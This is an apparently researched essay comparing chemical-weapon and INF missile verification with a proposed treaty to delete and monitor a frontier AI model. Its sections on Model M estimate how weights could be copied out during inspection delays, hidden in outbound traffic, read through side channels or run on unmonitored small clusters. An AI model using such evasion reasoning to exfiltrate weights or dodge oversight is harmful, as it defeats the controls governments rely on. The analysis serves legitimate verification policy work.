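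The amendments never closed the gaps in Syria's declaration. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons, along with the sites behind three chemical attacks in March 2017. Syria did none of what the Council asked, according to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), and in April 2021 the other members suspended its voting rights. The same year, Syria refused a visa to the leading expert on the team that was checking its declaration. The organisation's head described the whole period as "11 years of obstruction" in OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General Under Agenda Item 6(C)* (2025).

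Inspectors could show that the declaration was wrong, but Assad's government decided where they went and whom they met. After December 2024, the new government opened sites and files to them and let them interview former weapons scientists. By May 2026, OPCW teams had visited more than 20 of the 100 or more suspected locations. At one site they took samples from corroding buried barrels, and laboratories identified two chemical warfare agents in the samples.

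The major find came that month, at undeclared sites in the centre of the country and near the northern coast. Syrian specialists traced the munitions, and OPCW inspectors confirmed them. The Arabic news site Arab 48 (2026) reported that Syria's mission to the OPCW had counted 54 bombs like those dropped on the town of Ltamenah in 2017 and 25 surface-to-surface munitions like those fired at Eastern Ghouta in 2013. The searchers also found ingredients for sarin and equipment for mixing it. Police had arrested 18 people, including senior officers and former scientists.

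Much of the search relied on documents. By early June Syria's new government had handed over more than 60,000 pages and arranged 32 visits by inspectors, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). France warned the UN Security Council that the find was only beginning to show the extent of the hidden programme, while Russia questioned how quickly the OPCW was assigning blame. By September Russia was commending Syria's progress, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials*.

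Syria's foreign minister said in Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog* that the country corrected its declaration in June, adding a production facility, two storage facilities and the concealed munitions. Syria regained its rights in the OPCW on 9 July, and in August inspectors watched the destruction of 42 bombs, 12 fewer than the mission had counted in May. It is unclear from public reports whether the other 12 still await destruction.

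In May the OPCW still had 19 of its 26 questions about Syria's declaration open, and it had begun an inventory of every site, munition and piece of equipment in the programme (OPCW, 2026). In October its new head, Sabrina Dallafior, said the most urgent task was to assess the sites that posed the greatest risk of weapons spreading (Hindustan Times, *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*). The latest account, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 24 November 2026), reports that Dallafior told the OPCW's members that a team had identified more suspected weapons equipment early that month, and that Syrian ministers had agreed to speed up the work.

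Even a willing government can lose track of weapons. Syrian officials had told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders near Aleppo, but the cylinders disappeared, and the army is investigating. The foreign minister said that records hidden or destroyed by Assad's officials, land mines and damaged buildings also make the search harder.

### Libya, Eastern Europe and Salisbury

When Libya joined the CWC in 2004, Muammar Gaddafi's government declared mustard agent in bulk containers and more than 3,000 empty bombs, but no filled munitions. OPCW inspectors checked this stock for seven years. Rebels overthrew Gaddafi in 2011, and that November the new authorities told the OPCW that they had found more chemical weapons. In January 2012 inspectors confirmed several hundred munitions filled with mustard, mostly artillery shells.

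A state can leave a stock undeclared without meaning to deceive. Albania declared no chemical weapons at first, but in late 2002 its officials came across 16 tonnes of agent in a mountain bunker. The communist government had acquired it decades earlier, and its successors had apparently lost track of it.

Under the INF Treaty, the undeclared weapons were SS-23s, Soviet missiles with a range of about 500 kilometres. Soviet crews destroyed the last of their 239 declared SS-23s in October 1989 while American inspectors watched. In March 1990, four months after the Berlin Wall opened, East Germany announced that its army had 24. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria soon acknowledged having some too.

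The Soviet Union said the missiles belonged to its allies because it had handed them over before signing the treaty. The American government accused it of bad faith for not disclosing them during the negotiations. American inspectors had visited Soviet missile bases in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, but the treaty allowed them into listed sites only, and the East German army's bases weren't listed. The 24 missiles in East Germany alone equalled a tenth of the number the Soviet Union had declared and destroyed.

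In Britain the evidence came from a poisoning in March 2018, when Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia collapsed on a bench in the city of Salisbury. Scientists at Porton Down, the British defence laboratory, identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. OPCW inspectors collected separate blood and environmental samples, and independent laboratories confirmed the result. The Skripals survived. In June a local man found a discarded perfume bottle containing the agent, and his partner, Dawn Sturgess, died in July after spraying it on her wrists.

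Britain blames Russian operatives for the 2018 Novichok attack in Salisbury, and repeated the accusation in November 2026 in the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. Russia denies it. The attack came five months after the OPCW marked the destruction of Russia's whole declared stock, which included no Novichok. A good laboratory could make enough to fill a perfume bottle, and investigators have not shown publicly whether the poison came from an old store or a fresh batch. Either would break the CWC, but only an old store would have been in Russia for inspectors to find in 2017.

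Routine inspection of declared sites did not uncover any of these weapons. Those in Syria, Libya and East Germany were found after new rulers opened the files. In Syria, inspectors detected the lie early by comparing samples with the declaration, but they did not reach the bombs until a decade later, after a revolution.

### Why nobody has used the challenge inspection

If a member of the CWC suspects another of hiding weapons, Article IX lets it ask the OPCW to inspect any place in that state, whether declared or not. This *challenge inspection* can begin on 12 hours' notice (Wasil, 2024, *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*). The host has no right to refuse, and the Executive Council can stop a request only if three quarters of its 41 members vote against it within 12 hours. No member has requested a challenge inspection in the 29 years since the Convention took effect.

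Governments haven't published their reasons for not requesting inspections, so any explanation has to be inferred from the rules and the politics. A government that wants an inspection must name the place. Britain could hardly have done so after Salisbury, since any of dozens of Russian laboratories could have made the poison. A government must also support its suspicion with evidence, which could expose a spy or reveal how much detail its satellites can capture.

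The rules then give a cheating state time to clear up, because the host can wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors land before letting them into the site. During that time, inspectors may check lorries leaving the site, but not people or their private cars. If the inspectors found nothing after that delay, the result would prove little, but the accused government would present it as proof of innocence.

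An accused state could also respond by requesting inspections of the accuser's military laboratories. The United States has been especially wary of this. Its 1998 law putting the CWC into effect lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, although the Convention allows no such refusal. In 1987, the same worry led Washington to drop its proposal that the INF Treaty allow inspections at any suspected site, once it looked likely that Soviet inspectors would get the same right in America.

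A member that is right about a violation also gains little. The OPCW can suspend the violator's rights, but it depends on the Security Council for anything tougher. Wasil points out that the Council did not enforce stricter measures against Syria, whose ally Russia holds a veto. Members could also get much of what they wanted in other ways. The OPCW sent special teams to Syria under separate decisions, and Britain invited inspectors to Salisbury.

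There is little evidence that the threat of a challenge inspection deters cheating if nobody ever carries one out. Gaddafi and Assad both joined the CWC and hid weapons while that threat was in force. Each year without a request also makes the first one look like a more serious accusation.

The rules would work even worse for a file. In the 108 hours before the inspectors could enter, the owner of Model M could copy it off the site 486 times over an ordinary data centre connection. An employee could also carry the portable drive out in a coat pocket, since the inspectors may not search people who leave.

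### How much doubt a clean search leaves

Suppose that 1,000 governments each say they have declared everything and 200 of them are lying. Inspectors search all 1,000 and have an 80 per cent chance of finding each hidden stock. They catch 160 of the liars and miss 40. They find nothing in 840 searches, which cover the 800 honest governments and the 40 liars they missed. The chance that any one of these 840 governments is still hiding something is 40 in 840, or 4.8 per cent.

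A poor search reduces doubt only slightly. If the inspectors have a 5 per cent chance of finding a hidden stock, they catch 10 of the 200 liars and miss 190. The remaining doubt is 190 in 990, or 19.2 per cent, down from 20 per cent before the search.

In general, if *p* is the chance of a hidden stock before the search and *d* is the chance that the search would find it, the remaining doubt after a clean search is

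p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

The numerator is the chance that a stock exists and the search misses it. The denominator is the chance that the search finds nothing, whether or not a stock exists. The formula assumes that inspectors never mistake something innocent for a hidden stock.

| Chance of a hidden stock before the search | Doubt left if d = 0.05 | if d = 0.5 | if d = 0.8 | if d = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
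| 5% | 4.8% | 2.6% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 19.2% | 11.1% | 4.8% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 48.7% | 33.3% | 16.7% | 4.8% |

The remaining doubt is 4.8 per cent in three cases. A government that people mostly trusted to begin with reaches that level after almost no search, while one that people half suspected needs a search that would find 95 out of 100 hidden stocks. So a treaty can reduce doubt by improving the search or by making cheating less likely in the first place.

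Repeating a weak search helps only if each attempt has an independent chance of finding the stock. If that chance is 5 per cent, it would take 32 searches to do as well as a single search with an 80 per cent chance. Inspectors returned to Libya's declared depots every year, but for the shells that Libya had left off its list, *d* was close to zero on each visit.

Neither number in the formula comes from an instrument alone. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) illustrates this with the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so Washington was asking for seven on-site inspections a year. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three. Daley argues that both figures were political judgements about how much doubt to accept. The two governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not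 cover underground tests.

More inspections can also expose more secrets. Daley's main worry about AI is that each extra measure of assurance may reveal something valuable, and that attempts to limit the exposure leave doubt. This constrains the search for M. Inspectors who looked through every drive the company owned would find a hidden copy much more often, but they would also see the company's research, its customers' files and perhaps its next product.

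### One missile and one copy

A low chance of finding each item matters less when a cheating country has to hide many. One SS-20 would have done little for the Soviet Union against thousands of American warheads, so American officials mainly had to worry about a hidden force large enough to matter. Suppose that meant 65 missiles, a tenth of the declared number, and that the Americans had only a 5 per cent chance of spotting each one. If those chances were independent, the Americans would have had a 96 per cent chance of spotting at least one. A hidden force also needs launchers, crews and maintenance, which satellites and spies might also notice.

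This reasoning fails for Model M because a company that hides one copy keeps everything M could do, and can copy it onto as many chips as it has to run it. An army that hides one missile keeps only a tiny fraction of its old arsenal.

M's weights come to 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and a 10-gigabit-per-second link can copy them in a little over 13 minutes. The version rounded to 4 bits per weight takes under three and a half minutes. A thief could be much less conspicuous by spreading the full transfer over a year, which would use about 250 kilobits a second, less than a high-quality music stream.

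Barnett calls verified deletion "an unsolved problem". He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants AI development halted. In Barnett's view, even logs that nobody can alter would not prove that every copy was gone, because an attacker might still read the weights from a chip through a *side channel*, such as its power use or radio emissions. The developer could do this far more easily than an outsider, because it has physical access to the hardware. Surveillance would also miss any copy taken before it started.

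Barnett's conclusion suits his institute's position, since he wants governments to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them. But disproving it would require a method for showing that no copy of a model is hidden anywhere in the world, and neither the arms control record nor the research on verifying AI agreements contains such a method.

Barnett's claim is about proof, but governments have signed treaties without it. The United States ratified the INF Treaty knowing that its inspectors could enter only listed sites. So the useful question for M is how much negotiators can reduce the doubt. There are three common replies to Barnett's pessimism.

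### A copy needs chips

To use a hidden copy of M, a cheat has to load its weights into the memory of AI chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the full version of M needs at least 13 of them and the rounded version needs 4. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of clusters larger than 16 H100s, so a hidden copy could run on a cluster below that threshold. Barnett considers it very likely that a dangerous model could run on an unmonitored cluster.

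Thirteen chips would be enough for a small team of hackers or engineers, but not for the customers of ten data centres. A government that wanted M to do the work of thousands of researchers would need thousands of chips, and those would be in data centres that inspectors already watch. Barnett mentions that monitors can catch such use there by looking for forbidden kinds of work or by checking that chips run only approved models.

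So this reply raises *d* a great deal for large-scale use, perhaps to 0.8 if the monitoring works, but hardly at all for a copy run on a dozen chips. Lowering the limit on unmonitored clusters would help, but would require tracking far more chip owners. Chip monitoring would also miss a copy while nobody runs it, so a government could keep M in a safe for ten years and bring it out when the treaty collapsed.

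### Confining the weights before deletion

If M had never left a few guarded buildings, a copy would have fewer ways to get out. MIRI's *Summary*, a digest of a longer study on verifying AI agreements, suggests that governments might be able to monitor every copy of a model if developers could keep its weights safe from theft in a small number of data centres.

One method is to limit how much data can leave each data centre. Suppose M answers 100 million questions a day from its ten data centres and each answer takes 2 kilobytes, so each data centre needs to send out 20 gigabytes a day. If a jointly controlled device capped traffic at that amount, a thief who hid the weights in 1 per cent of it would need 5,000 days, or almost 14 years, to get 1 terabyte out of one data centre. Sending the rounded version in pieces from all ten would take about four months, so the limit would have to come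 with checks on what the traffic contains.

Such a limit stops an outside thief or a lone employee at a keyboard, but the owner could still carry a drive out of the building. Inspectors would therefore also have to watch the doors and the disposal of broken hardware.

Confinement mostly lowers *p*, the chance that a hidden copy exists, and leaves *d* roughly unchanged. Lowering *p* can matter more than raising *d*. If strict confinement from the start of training cut *p* from 20 per cent to 5 per cent, a nearly useless search would leave the same 4.8 per cent doubt as a very good one does today. But M is already trained. Its weights have spent months in ten data centres with fast connections, and the link could have carried over 39,000 copies in a year at 13 minutes each. Confining M from the day the treaty takes effect would prevent new leaks but not undo old ones, so it would lower *p*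 only slightly. Confinement is a much stronger reply for models not yet trained, provided that inspectors are in the building before the first checkpoint.

### Insiders talk

Insiders have exposed many secret weapons programmes. The chemist Vil Mirzayanov told the press about the Soviet Novichok work in 1992, more than 25 years before the nerve agent was used in Salisbury. According to Wasil, Iranian whistleblowers revealed their country's secret nuclear programme, and inspectors then confirmed it. MIRI recommends protecting whistleblowers and agreeing in advance on interviews with insiders. Barnett writes that few researchers can advance AI, so a government that recruited the best of them for a secret programme would probably attract notice.

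Insider reports help most against a secret attempt to train a new model. Keeping a copy of M requires no recruits. One engineer could make the copy and two officials could know where it is. Suppose each of the three has a 2 per cent chance of talking in any year. The chance that at least one talks within five years is about 26 per cent. For a weapons programme with 200 insiders, the same rate gives a 98 per cent chance within the first year.

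The Syrian case suggests that 2 per cent is too high under a dictatorship. Many people must have known about Assad's hidden bombs, yet inspectors did not reach them until 2026. It also suggests that talk alone is not enough, because by 2015 inspectors had good reason to think that Syria was lying but still needed the location. A whistleblower who says that the company kept a copy of M, but does not know where, would leave the rival government in the same position.

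Insiders are more useful for finding undeclared stocks in countries with free courts and a free press. If M's owner is American and its rival belongs to a closed state, an American secret is more likely to leak than one of the rival's, so relying on insiders would benefit the closed state more than the United States.

### What the replies add up to

The values below are rough guesses meant only to show which reply matters most. Each row starts from a 20 per cent chance that the owner kept a copy, except the last, where confinement has cut that chance to 5 per cent.

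| Measure, taken alone | Assumed d | Doubt left |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the company's sites | 0.05 | 19.2% |
| Monitoring chips, with the copy running on 13 of them | 0.1 | 18.4% |
| Insiders, with three people in the secret for five years | 0.26 | 15.6% |
| Monitoring chips, with the copy running on thousands | 0.8 | 4.8% |
| Confinement from the start of training, plus a site search | 0.05 | 4.8% |

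If the site search, the chip monitoring and the insiders work independently, together they would have a 37 per cent chance of finding a copy of M that a cheat runs on 13 chips. That leaves a doubt of almost 14 per cent. If the cheat runs M on thousands of chips, the doubt falls to about 3 per cent. Rollback could therefore give each government fair confidence that the other was not running its old model at scale, but very little confidence that the other had deleted the model.

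The starting figure of 20 per cent may also be too low. A government that sees a 14 per cent chance that its rival kept a copy has a reason to keep one itself, and the rival can work this out too. To hide missiles as insurance, the Soviet Union would have needed bases and crews and risked being caught by satellite photographs, whereas a spare copy of M needs only a portable drive and a safe.

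## Preventing replacement after destruction

If both governments erased every copy of their models, including any offline backups, each would still have the engineers, data and chips to train another one. States that gave up chemical weapons and missiles also kept the knowledge to make more, so both treaties put controls on factories as well as stockpiles.

### Chemical plants and the wider industry

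Article V of the CWC required members to close their chemical weapons plants within 90 days and destroy them within ten years. Members declared 97 plants, destroyed 74 and converted the other 23 to peaceful work, such as making medicines. The Convention allowed conversion only where a state could show a compelling need. A converted plant also had to be no easier to turn back into a weapons plant than any ordinary chemical plant, and inspectors could keep visiting it for ten years.

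Ordinary chemical plants can also make poisons, so the Convention covers civilian industry too. It sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents, mustard and other chemicals with almost no peaceful use, and a state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which is used in inks and dyes but can also be turned into mustard. Schedule 3 includes phosgene. Companies that handle more than set amounts of these chemicals must declare it, and OPCW inspectors visit some of them. Before the Covid pandemic, inspectors made 241 industry inspections a year across roughly 5,000 sites open to inspection, an average of about one visit per site every 20 years.

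Visits that rare would probably miss a small batch. They are more useful against a state trying to rebuild an arsenal of hundreds of tonnes in a commercial plant, because that would take large deliveries and many workers over a long period. The lists can also fall out of date. Schedule 1 did not name the Novichok agents when attackers used one in Salisbury in March 2018, and the members added them only in November 2019.

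### The gates at Votkinsk and Magna

An exception to the INF Treaty's production ban let the Soviet Union keep building the SS-25, whose first stage resembled the SS-20's. Soviet workers assembled the SS-25 at Votkinsk, where they had also assembled the SS-20. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the two missiles' canisters and railcars were also similar in size and weight. American officials worried that the factory could ship a banned SS-20 inside an SS-25 canister.

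Ritter (2019), then a Marine officer on the first American team at Votkinsk, recalls in *A Nuclear Weapons Treaty Died Today* that this problem arose late. Early in the talks, the Soviet Union wanted to keep some SS-20s, and the United States insisted on permanent inspectors at the factory. When Soviet negotiators agreed to give up every SS-20, the inspectors seemed unnecessary. But in November 1987, weeks before the signing, the Soviet side disclosed the SS-20's resemblance to the SS-25, and the negotiators put the inspectors back.

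Under the INF Treaty, each side could station up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's factories, day and night, for 13 years. They could patrol the fence but not go inside. The United States had no missile that resembled a banned one, so for reciprocity it accepted inspectors at the Hercules plant in Magna, Utah, which had made Pershing II rocket motors until 1987.

The inspection protocol, in the treaty text at the Reagan Library, required any vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile to leave by a single gate with one road and one railway line. The checks there went in order:

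- The plant declared every shipment that was large and heavy enough to be an SS-20 or its longest stage, and stated whether it contained a missile.
- Inspectors could weigh and measure any vehicle, and let it go if it was too small or too light.
- If the plant had declared no missile, inspectors could look inside, and the plant had to prove that any large covered object was harmless.
- If the plant had declared a missile, inspectors could measure the canister from outside and X-ray it. Eight times a year they could also look inside a canister.

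Eight openings a year would have been a weak check on their own. Suppose Votkinsk shipped 50 missiles a year and one was a disguised SS-20. Inspectors opening eight canisters at random would have had a 16 per cent chance of finding it. If ten of the 50 were disguised, the chance of finding at least one would have been 86 per cent. The X-ray machine was supposed to make up for this weakness by checking every missile.

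For the first 20 months the inspectors had no working X-ray machine. Ritter describes colleagues squeezing into railcars with clipboards and measuring tape. At Magna, Soviet inspectors used a tape and a fixed rod to measure vehicles from the plant, which had 400 to 500 entering and leaving each week, according to the Federation of American Scientists history. They were looking for anything longer than 3.68 metres and wider than 1.02 metres, the size of a Pershing II first stage.

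The X-ray machine also caused the worst dispute of the monitoring. In March 1990 Soviet officials had not yet accepted that it was ready for use, and the American team kept one loaded railcar under guard for eight days while the two governments argued. The Federation of American Scientists recounts that on 9 March the plant moved the railcar out and sent two more missiles through the gate without X-rays. The Secretary of State, James Baker, protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and experts from both capitals spent five days at the plant. By the end of the month inspectors were X-raying the railcars.

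### The missile that ended the treaty

The INF Treaty's right to monitor factory gates expired in 2001. Inspectors at the gates could not have caught the Russian 9M729, the missile that led to the treaty's end, because the right covered only factories that assembled ballistic missiles, and the 9M729 is a cruise missile.

Daniel Coats, then the US Director of National Intelligence, said in November 2018 that Russia had begun secretly developing the 9M729 missile "probably by the mid-2000s", according to the Congressional Research Service. He said Russia disguised the missile by splitting its tests into two kinds, each of which could be legal. The INF Treaty let either side test a sea-launched or air-launched cruise missile at any range from a fixed test launcher on land. It also allowed mobile ground-launched missiles with ranges under 500 kilometres. Coats said Russia first flew the 9M729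 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Together, he said, the tests let Russia develop a mobile missile with a banned range.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2008 | American officials notice suspicious Russian activity |
| 2013 | The United States raises the matter with Russia |
| July 2014 | The State Department publicly accuses Russia of a violation |
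| December 2016 | Russia reportedly deploys the missile |
| Late 2017 | The United States names it as the 9M729 |
| 2 February 2019 | Washington gives notice of withdrawal, and both sides suspend the treaty |
| 2 August 2019 | The treaty lapses |

Russia denied the accusation. After Washington published the missile's name, Russian officials acknowledged that it existed but said that its longest flight, at Kapustin Yar in September 2017, had covered only about 480 kilometres. The United States said it had given Russia the coordinates of the tests and the names of the companies that built the missile. It published no flight data, so outsiders had to judge the case without the main evidence. Some independent Russian specialists were unconvinced by the American case. Pyotr Topychkanov of the Carnegie Moscow Center told The Moscow Times (2017) that Kapustin Yar was a test site, unsuited to permanent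 deployment, and a difficult place to test intermediate-range missiles.

He spoke more than a year before Coats explained how the two kinds of test fitted together. The American case is stronger, partly because Russia acknowledged the missile only after the United States had named it. But neither side could settle the question by inspection, because the right to inspect had expired.

In January 2019 Russia offered to display the missile and demonstrate its range if the United States would show that its missile defence launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. Washington refused and demanded that Russia destroy the missile. Russia then showed the canister to foreign military attachés. American officials stayed away, arguing that a display could not show how far the missile flew.

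The INF Treaty collapsed for other reasons besides the 9M729. As early as March 2005, the Russian defence minister sounded out Washington about leaving the treaty, according to Arms Control Wonk's *How the INF Treaty died*. China and Pakistan had built missiles that the treaty did not restrict, and American planners also saw it as a constraint. On 18 August 2019, 16 days after the treaty lapsed, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty had banned.

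### Missiles since 2019

Vladimir Putin promised in 2019 that Russia would not deploy missiles of the kind the INF Treaty had banned in any region until American ones arrived there. The Russian foreign ministry ended that moratorium on 4 August 2025 and blamed Western deployments, according to TASS's *Russia no longer considers itself bound by moratorium*. It cited American plans to station two new systems, Typhon and Dark Eagle, in Germany from 2026, according to Millennium Post's *Russia says it no longer will abide by its self-imposed moratorium* (2025). The United States had already taken Typhon launchers to the Philippines in April 2024.

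Before it ended the moratorium, Russia had also used a missile of this class in war, firing a new medium-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro on 21 November 2024. Inquisitr's *Russian President Vladimir Putin Deploys Nuclear-Capable Missiles in Belarus Sparking Escalation Fears*, which cites Reuters, reports that Russia released video of the system on duty in Belarus at the end of December 2025 and that satellite images showed it at an airfield there. Belarus's president, Alexander Lukashenko, has said his country will host ten.

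### What the elimination achieved

Russia and the United States had no declared missiles of this class from May 1991, about 25 years before the first reported deployment of the 9M729 in December 2016. Physical destruction explains only part of that gap. For most of the period, neither government wanted the missiles back badly enough to break the treaty. By Coats's dates, Russia needed about ten years to develop and test the 9M729 in secret. The Soviet Union of 1991 could have built a replacement much faster, since Votkinsk was still assembling a missile with a very similar first stage.

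The years without these missiles were still useful. The Soviet Union fell apart seven months after crews destroyed the last SS-20, so Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan did not inherit regiments of them along with the other nuclear weapons on their soil. The new force also appears far smaller than the old one. The Soviet Union destroyed 654 SS-20s with three warheads each, or 1,962 warheads. Public reports since 2016 describe several battalions of cruise missiles and ten planned Oreshnik systems in Belarus, though no inspectors now count them.

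The INF Treaty slowed replacement because factories had to stop making the missiles, any new missile needed flight tests that the other side could watch for, and restarting production took years. Retraining an AI model involves no flight test and takes less time every year.

### How soon someone could match Model M

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training. Barnett cites published estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. That range is very wide, but even at the low end, a fixed compute cap gradually stops preventing anyone from reproducing M's abilities.

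Suppose a model used *R* times as much training compute as the cap allows, and the compute needed falls by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years a developer needs only 1/*gᵗ* of the original compute. The model can be matched legally once *gᵗ* equals *R*, which gives

t = ln R / ln g

For a model trained at ten times the cap, the answer is 2.1 years if *g* is 3 (ln 10 / ln 3) and about 0.6 years, or seven months, if *g* is 60 (ln 10 / ln 60). M was trained at 50 times the cap.

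| Training compute compared with the limit | *g* = 60 | *g* = 10 | *g* = 3 | *g* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.6 years | 1.0 years | 2.1 years | 5.7 years |
| 50 times (Model M and the cap) | 1.0 years | 1.7 years | 3.6 years | 9.6 years |
| 100 times | 1.1 years | 2.0 years | 4.2 years | 11.4 years |

The last column lies outside the published range and shows what would happen if governments managed to slow research. The last row applies to clusters of 16 H100 chips, the largest that the current draft treaties leave unmonitored. Such a cluster can perform at most about 5 × 10²³ operations in a year, a hundredth of the number used to train M. After 4.2 years at the slow rate, or 1.1 years at the fast rate, it could train a model equal to M in a year without exceeding the limit on cluster size.

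These figures rest on several assumptions, the most important being that progress continues at its past rate. Researchers achieved that rate when they could run experiments of any size, so a cap might slow them down, but AI systems that help with research might speed them up. The formula also treats compute as the only obstacle. That is reasonable for M's own company, which still has its data and staff, but a newcomer would take longer. Two models that do equally well on tests may also differ in ways that matter to users or to an army.

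The owner's lead starts to run out when M finishes training, so if M is already a year old when the treaty takes effect, a year of that lead is gone. Even if M is brand new, withdrawal and destruction take 270 days. After the last two drives are shredded, 2.8 years would remain before anyone could legally match M at the slow rate, and 79 days at the fast rate. At the fast rate, a model trained at ten times the cap would be matched 65 days before its drive was shredded.

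Negotiators could lower the cap as methods improve. In an emergency, the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It* lets the head of its proposed agency change the threshold immediately for 30 days. After that, a majority of a 15-member council has to agree to the change. At the slow rate, the cap would have to fall by two thirds every year to keep M out of reach. After 4.2 years it would have fallen from 10²⁴ FLOP to 10²², which would be very hard to enforce because 16 chips can perform that much computation in a week.

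### Monitoring chips until they are destroyed

The drafters' main safeguard is the chip register. Every cluster on it would have to be at a declared site, and each state would update the list every 90 days. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and officials could watch the move.

The rule on broken chips resembles the missile protocol. A defective or surplus chip counts as working until officials certify that they have seen it destroyed, and the owner may not salvage parts without permission. Otherwise, an owner could report a thousand chips as scrap and install them somewhere else. With the rule, the total on the register would go down only through certified destruction, as the Soviet missile total did.

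New chips would need something like the gates at Votkinsk, but measuring vehicles would not work because a worker could carry an AI chip out in a bag, whereas an SS-20 needed a railcar. Inspectors would have to follow individual chips from the factory through packaging to the data centre. The draft also covers the special memory that AI chips use, and would halt production wherever monitoring is not possible. Few factories make advanced chips, so this part may be practical. Barnett thinks tracking new chips would be considerably easier than finding those already sold, especially smuggled ones with no records.

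Inspectors also need to know what the chips are being used for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reviews 20 mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty needs most are the least developed. Software that recognises training from signs such as power use and network traffic has reached 95 per cent accuracy, but only in tests with cooperative operators. Nobody has systematically measured how it performs when the operator disguises the training. Some AI chips already have counters that record their operations, but these were designed for debugging, and the chip's owner could probably tamper with them.

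A tamper-resistant meter inside each chip would be better. One proposed design would spread 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each counting down an allowance of permitted operations. The blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of the chip's area. No working prototype exists. The review cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years before enough chips have the meters, a total of 5.5 to 8 years. Even at the slow rate, developers could legally match M within 3.6 years, before enough chips are expected to have the meters.

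Until then, governments would rely on resident inspectors, cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work on the agency's own machines. If those methods don't give enough assurance, the draft requires owners to switch the chips off and lets inspectors confirm they stay off. Inspectors could check this easily, but it would also shut down permitted models, which Barnett and the drafters want to keep running.

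### Restricting research

Chip monitoring can stop a developer from breaking the cap but not keep the cap as strict when training methods improve, so Barnett argues that governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

The draft treaty would restrict research on better training methods, training spread across many small clusters, new kinds of AI and faster chips. The agency would decide which research to ban and which to allow under supervision. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. Inspectors could interview people who used to do such research, track where they work, and place auditors inside organisations that might restart it.

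The CWC provides little precedent for a ban on teaching and publishing AI methods. It bans making the weapons, but chemists may still study how nerve agents work, and inspectors look for chemicals rather than knowledge. The closest precedent the drafters cite is the American law that treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone writes it down. In 1979 the government tried to use this law to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from describing how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether the law violated free speech. A ban on AI methods would face the same free speech objection and would cover a far larger field.

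One argument for trying to prevent replacement is that inspectors would have few people to watch. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, estimated in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge compute budget to build a frontier model. The argument weakens if AI systems can do the research themselves, because inspectors could interview all of those people and learn nothing about what a model was doing on a few chips.

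Keeping M in use could speed up such research, which would make *g* larger and shorten the time before others catch up.

In the table above, a research ban that cut *g* from 3 to 1.5 would lengthen the time developers need to match M legally from 3.6 years to 9.6. Nobody knows whether a ban could cut *g* that much, and some progress would still come from work on permitted models and from states outside the treaty.

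### Replacing the chips that can train

A more drastic option is to phase out chips that can train large models in favor of chips that can only run them. Training on many chips requires them to exchange updates at very high speed, while running a finished model needs much less communication, so the draft would let the agency restrict the connections between chips. An owner could undo a limit set in software or network equipment, but a chip built without fast connections would be much harder to convert to training. A manufacturer could go further and build the weights of one permitted model into the circuits. Such a chip could not run a hidden copy of M or train its successor.

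The CWC's test for converted chemical plants would be a sensible standard for replacement chips, which should be no easier to use for training than ordinary computer hardware. It is an open question whether anyone can build a chip that meets this test and still runs useful models at a reasonable cost. If owners normally replace their chips every five years, a phase-out on that cycle would take about five years after the new chips went on sale.

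The main reason to give up training chips along with the model, despite the drawbacks, is that treaties can end. The INF Treaty allowed either side to leave with six months' notice. If M's owner still had 10,000 training chips, it could train M again in 58 days once the treaty no longer applied, even if monitoring had been perfect until then. A government without such chips would first have to manufacture them, and the other parties would probably notice in time to respond.

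| Safeguard | What it would prevent | When it could work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored chips with certified destruction | Secret training runs above the cap | Registers within 120 days; meters inside chips in five and a half to eight years | Small or smuggled clusters, and a government that leaves the treaty |
| Research restrictions | Legal models that catch up with M | Within months, if governments passed the laws | Hard to check, and AI systems could do the research |
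| Phase-out of training-capable chips | Large training runs, even for a while after the treaty ends | Probably more than five years | Nobody has yet shown that such chips would be both useful and hard to convert |

Monitoring would have to come first, because research limits don't stop a developer who already knows how to build M, and a phase-out needs a register of the remaining chips. After monitoring, research limits add the most time. Of the three, only the phase-out would still slow a government after it withdrew.

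### What deletion buys without them

M's owner would keep everything except the weights, so how long deletion delays a replacement depends almost entirely on the other controls. The figures below count from the day the weights are destroyed and assume that M was new when its withdrawal began.

| Controls in force | Time until someone could have M's equal |
|---|---|
| None | 58 days of computing on 10,000 chips |
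| Cap only, with *g* at 60 | 79 days |
| Cap only, with *g* at 3 | 2.8 years |
| Cap and research limits, with *g* at 1.5 | 8.9 years |

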